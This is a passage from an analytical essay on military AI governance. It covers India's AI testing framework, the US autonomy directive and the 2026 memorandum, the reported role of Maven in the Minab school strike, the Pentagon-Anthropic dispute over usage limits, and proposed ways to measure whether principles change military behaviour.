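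India has concentrated on testing. In October 2024 its chief of defence staff released a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in the armed forces. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Human responsibility is not one of them, although India's ambassador told the UN in 2026 that states cannot transfer this responsibility to machines. Such a framework could affect purchases more directly than a general statement about responsibility, because a product can pass or fail a test. India has not endorsed the A Coruña text, so a government can evidently write rules for military AI without endorsing a summit's principles.

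### The American directive in 2026

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon finished it on time.

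The memorandum leaves the future of the principle unclear. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing them. But its public text does not contain the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions "appropriate human oversight" only in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. The clause on commanders' accountability concerns the rights and privacy of Americans, not the people a strike might kill. A classified annex may contain stronger requirements.

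Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) gives a neutral account of a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. EPIC, an American privacy group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). But "removing guardrails" overstates the change for autonomous weapons, because the memorandum orders an update to the directive and does not cancel it.

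A defence secretary can rewrite the American directive, so some members of Congress want to put its rule into a statute, which only Congress could change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, trace a provision on human authority over lethal force to Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona.

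The Pentagon is preparing to field many more autonomous weapons. According to CSIS, its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the memo came two months after Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, proposed the command. None of this breaches the principle of human responsibility, which does not limit how many autonomous weapons a state may have, so an armed force can apply the principle faithfully and still become much more autonomous.

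### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 REAIM texts and sponsored its own declaration, but it declined to endorse the A Coruña text. About three weeks later, on 28 February 2026, it and Israel attacked Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, which gives some idea of how much checking "appropriate" judgement would have required. It does not prove that anyone rushed, since many officers work at once and planners may have studied some targets for months.

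On the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from about 150 to 175 dead, and most of the victims were children. By September the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026).

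The reasons for the strike are known only from press reports and interested parties. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. It also cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline overstates them, because the officials named AI as only one of several factors. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

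These explanations can all be true at once. If an old record still listed the building as part of a military site, the software could have worked as designed and passed the error on to an officer, who trusted the software and approved the strike. Palantir's denial would then be correct, but overreliance on its product would still have helped cause the deaths. Old records have also led to mistaken strikes without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and US officials blamed outdated maps. The question is whether, without Maven, an analyst would have had the time and the duty to look at a recent picture.

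If Petraeus is right, a person made the decision, so the strike satisfied the principle of human responsibility in its narrowest sense, but the principle also means that people answer for the result. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members. However, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Newsweek reported on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, that the Pentagon had not released its findings. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has been held to account, or for what.

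In this case, endorsing the principles did not prevent the kind of disaster they are meant to prevent. The principles may still have had some effect, since nobody outside the armed forces knows how many bad recommendations American officers rejected on the same day. The reported staffing cuts are the strongest reason not to rely on written commitments, because a policy that requires people to check a machine's work achieves little if the government removes the people who do the checking.

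US Central Command, which ran the campaign, later tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, The Yeshiva World reported. The deaths and the publicity explain this change in practice better than any summit text does. A second program might catch an outdated image that the first one missed, but it would be less useful if officers came to trust it as readily as they trusted the first.

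### When the supplier sets the limit

A company can also restrict what an armed force does with AI. It can write forbidden uses into the contract, which gives it grounds to object or withdraw, or it can design the model to refuse them. Such limits may be more specific than an international principle, and the company can enforce them directly. In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tested how much a company can restrict military use.

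Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the quoted wording, and the dates given below, from the later court opinion.

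| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Hegseth tells the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth demands that Anthropic accept such a term by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Claude is a significant supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |

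The Pentagon held that the law should set the limits on how it uses AI, and that a supplier should not be able to add its own. It also feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from performing tasks the department considered authorised. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that two of the three appeals judges who heard the case found that fear reasonable. This is a serious worry for any armed force, since a commander cannot rely on software that may stop working during an operation. CSIS argues on similar grounds that the US military should own the software that directs its drones, so that no chief executive's decision can interrupt it.

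Anthropic was concerned that the Pentagon could use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Its lawyers argue that the government has punished it for refusing Pentagon demands and did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. They say the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the argument that other companies could now face punishment for doing the same.

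The courts have ruled differently because the government used two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful, finding that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

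The dispute suggests that a supplier's terms do little to limit a customer that can buy elsewhere. The June memorandum weakens those terms further by directing agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or secretly change an AI system that American forces depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year.

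Anthropic's terms would not necessarily have affected the strike on Minab either. They ruled out autonomous warfare, but Maven, which reportedly ran Claude at the time, recommends targets to people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). A supplier that does not know how a customer uses its product will struggle to tell whether the customer has broken its terms.

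A developing state has less power than the Pentagon to refuse a supplier's conditions, so company terms could restrict the countries that buy military AI more than the country that leads in making it. Like the Pentagon, these buyers have reason to worry about a company that can switch off their software, but they depend on foreign companies and have less money to find a replacement.

### Sceptics, supporters and a fair test

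Sceptics argue that the principles are too vague to break, that nobody monitors them, and that governments ignore them under pressure. Pearson asks whether multilateral agreements can have any effect in practice while the most powerful states openly sideline them. She attributes the danger more to a fading will to uphold norms than to a lack of them. The American record since 2023 fits this view fairly well. The wording on human judgement has survived, but the US government, which promoted it abroad, has since lost interest in the summits and declined to join the UN exchanges.

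Supporters reply that principles work slowly, through training, purchasing and cooperation between allies. UNIDIR points to its voluntary guidelines for companies, which are meant to help governments understand what responsible procurement involves. NATO's principles could work in a similar way, since members already had a shared text for judging the Maven software when the alliance bought it in 2025. These routes are plausible, but the examples don't show that principles have changed what armed forces do.

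Supporters also argue that principles give critics a standard to hold armed forces to. The Senate committee's draft is some evidence for this, since its members could take the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the Pentagon's own directive and try to make it law. The Minab strike is weaker evidence, because the UN mission judged it by the law of war, under which it could speak of a possible war crime. A finding that the United States had departed from the Seoul text would have carried much less weight.

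To settle the argument, researchers would have to compare armed forces that adopted a principle with similar ones that did not, before and after the adoption. Suppose that the share of military AI purchases with independent testing rose from 40 to 70 per cent among the adopters, and from 35 to 55 per cent among the others. These numbers are invented. The estimated effect of the principle would be:

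(70 − 40) − (55 − 35) = 10 percentage points

Researchers who studied only the adopters would credit the principle with all 30 points, although 20 of them probably reflect a general trend towards more testing. Even the remaining 10 could overstate the principle's effect, because governments that already planned to test their systems are more likely to endorse a text that recommends it. Researchers would therefore want to know what each ministry had planned beforehand. Procurement contracts are the best place to start, since some governments publish them.

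Conduct in war is much harder to study because the records are secret, but an experiment could test part of it. An armed force could randomly divide its targeting officers into two groups and train only one in the agreed principles. Both groups would then review the same simulated target recommendations, some based on outdated images, under time pressure. If the principles matter, the trained officers should reject more of the flawed recommendations without rejecting many more of the sound ones. Sceptics would expect the two groups to perform about equally.

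Pearson raises the question of impact but does not measure it, and UNIDIR describes its work on policy and procurement without testing what has changed as a result. Governments that endorsed the A Coruña text could supply some of the missing evidence. The audit trails they agreed to encourage could record how often officers overrule the software, and a ministry could publish that figure as a yearly average without revealing any targets.
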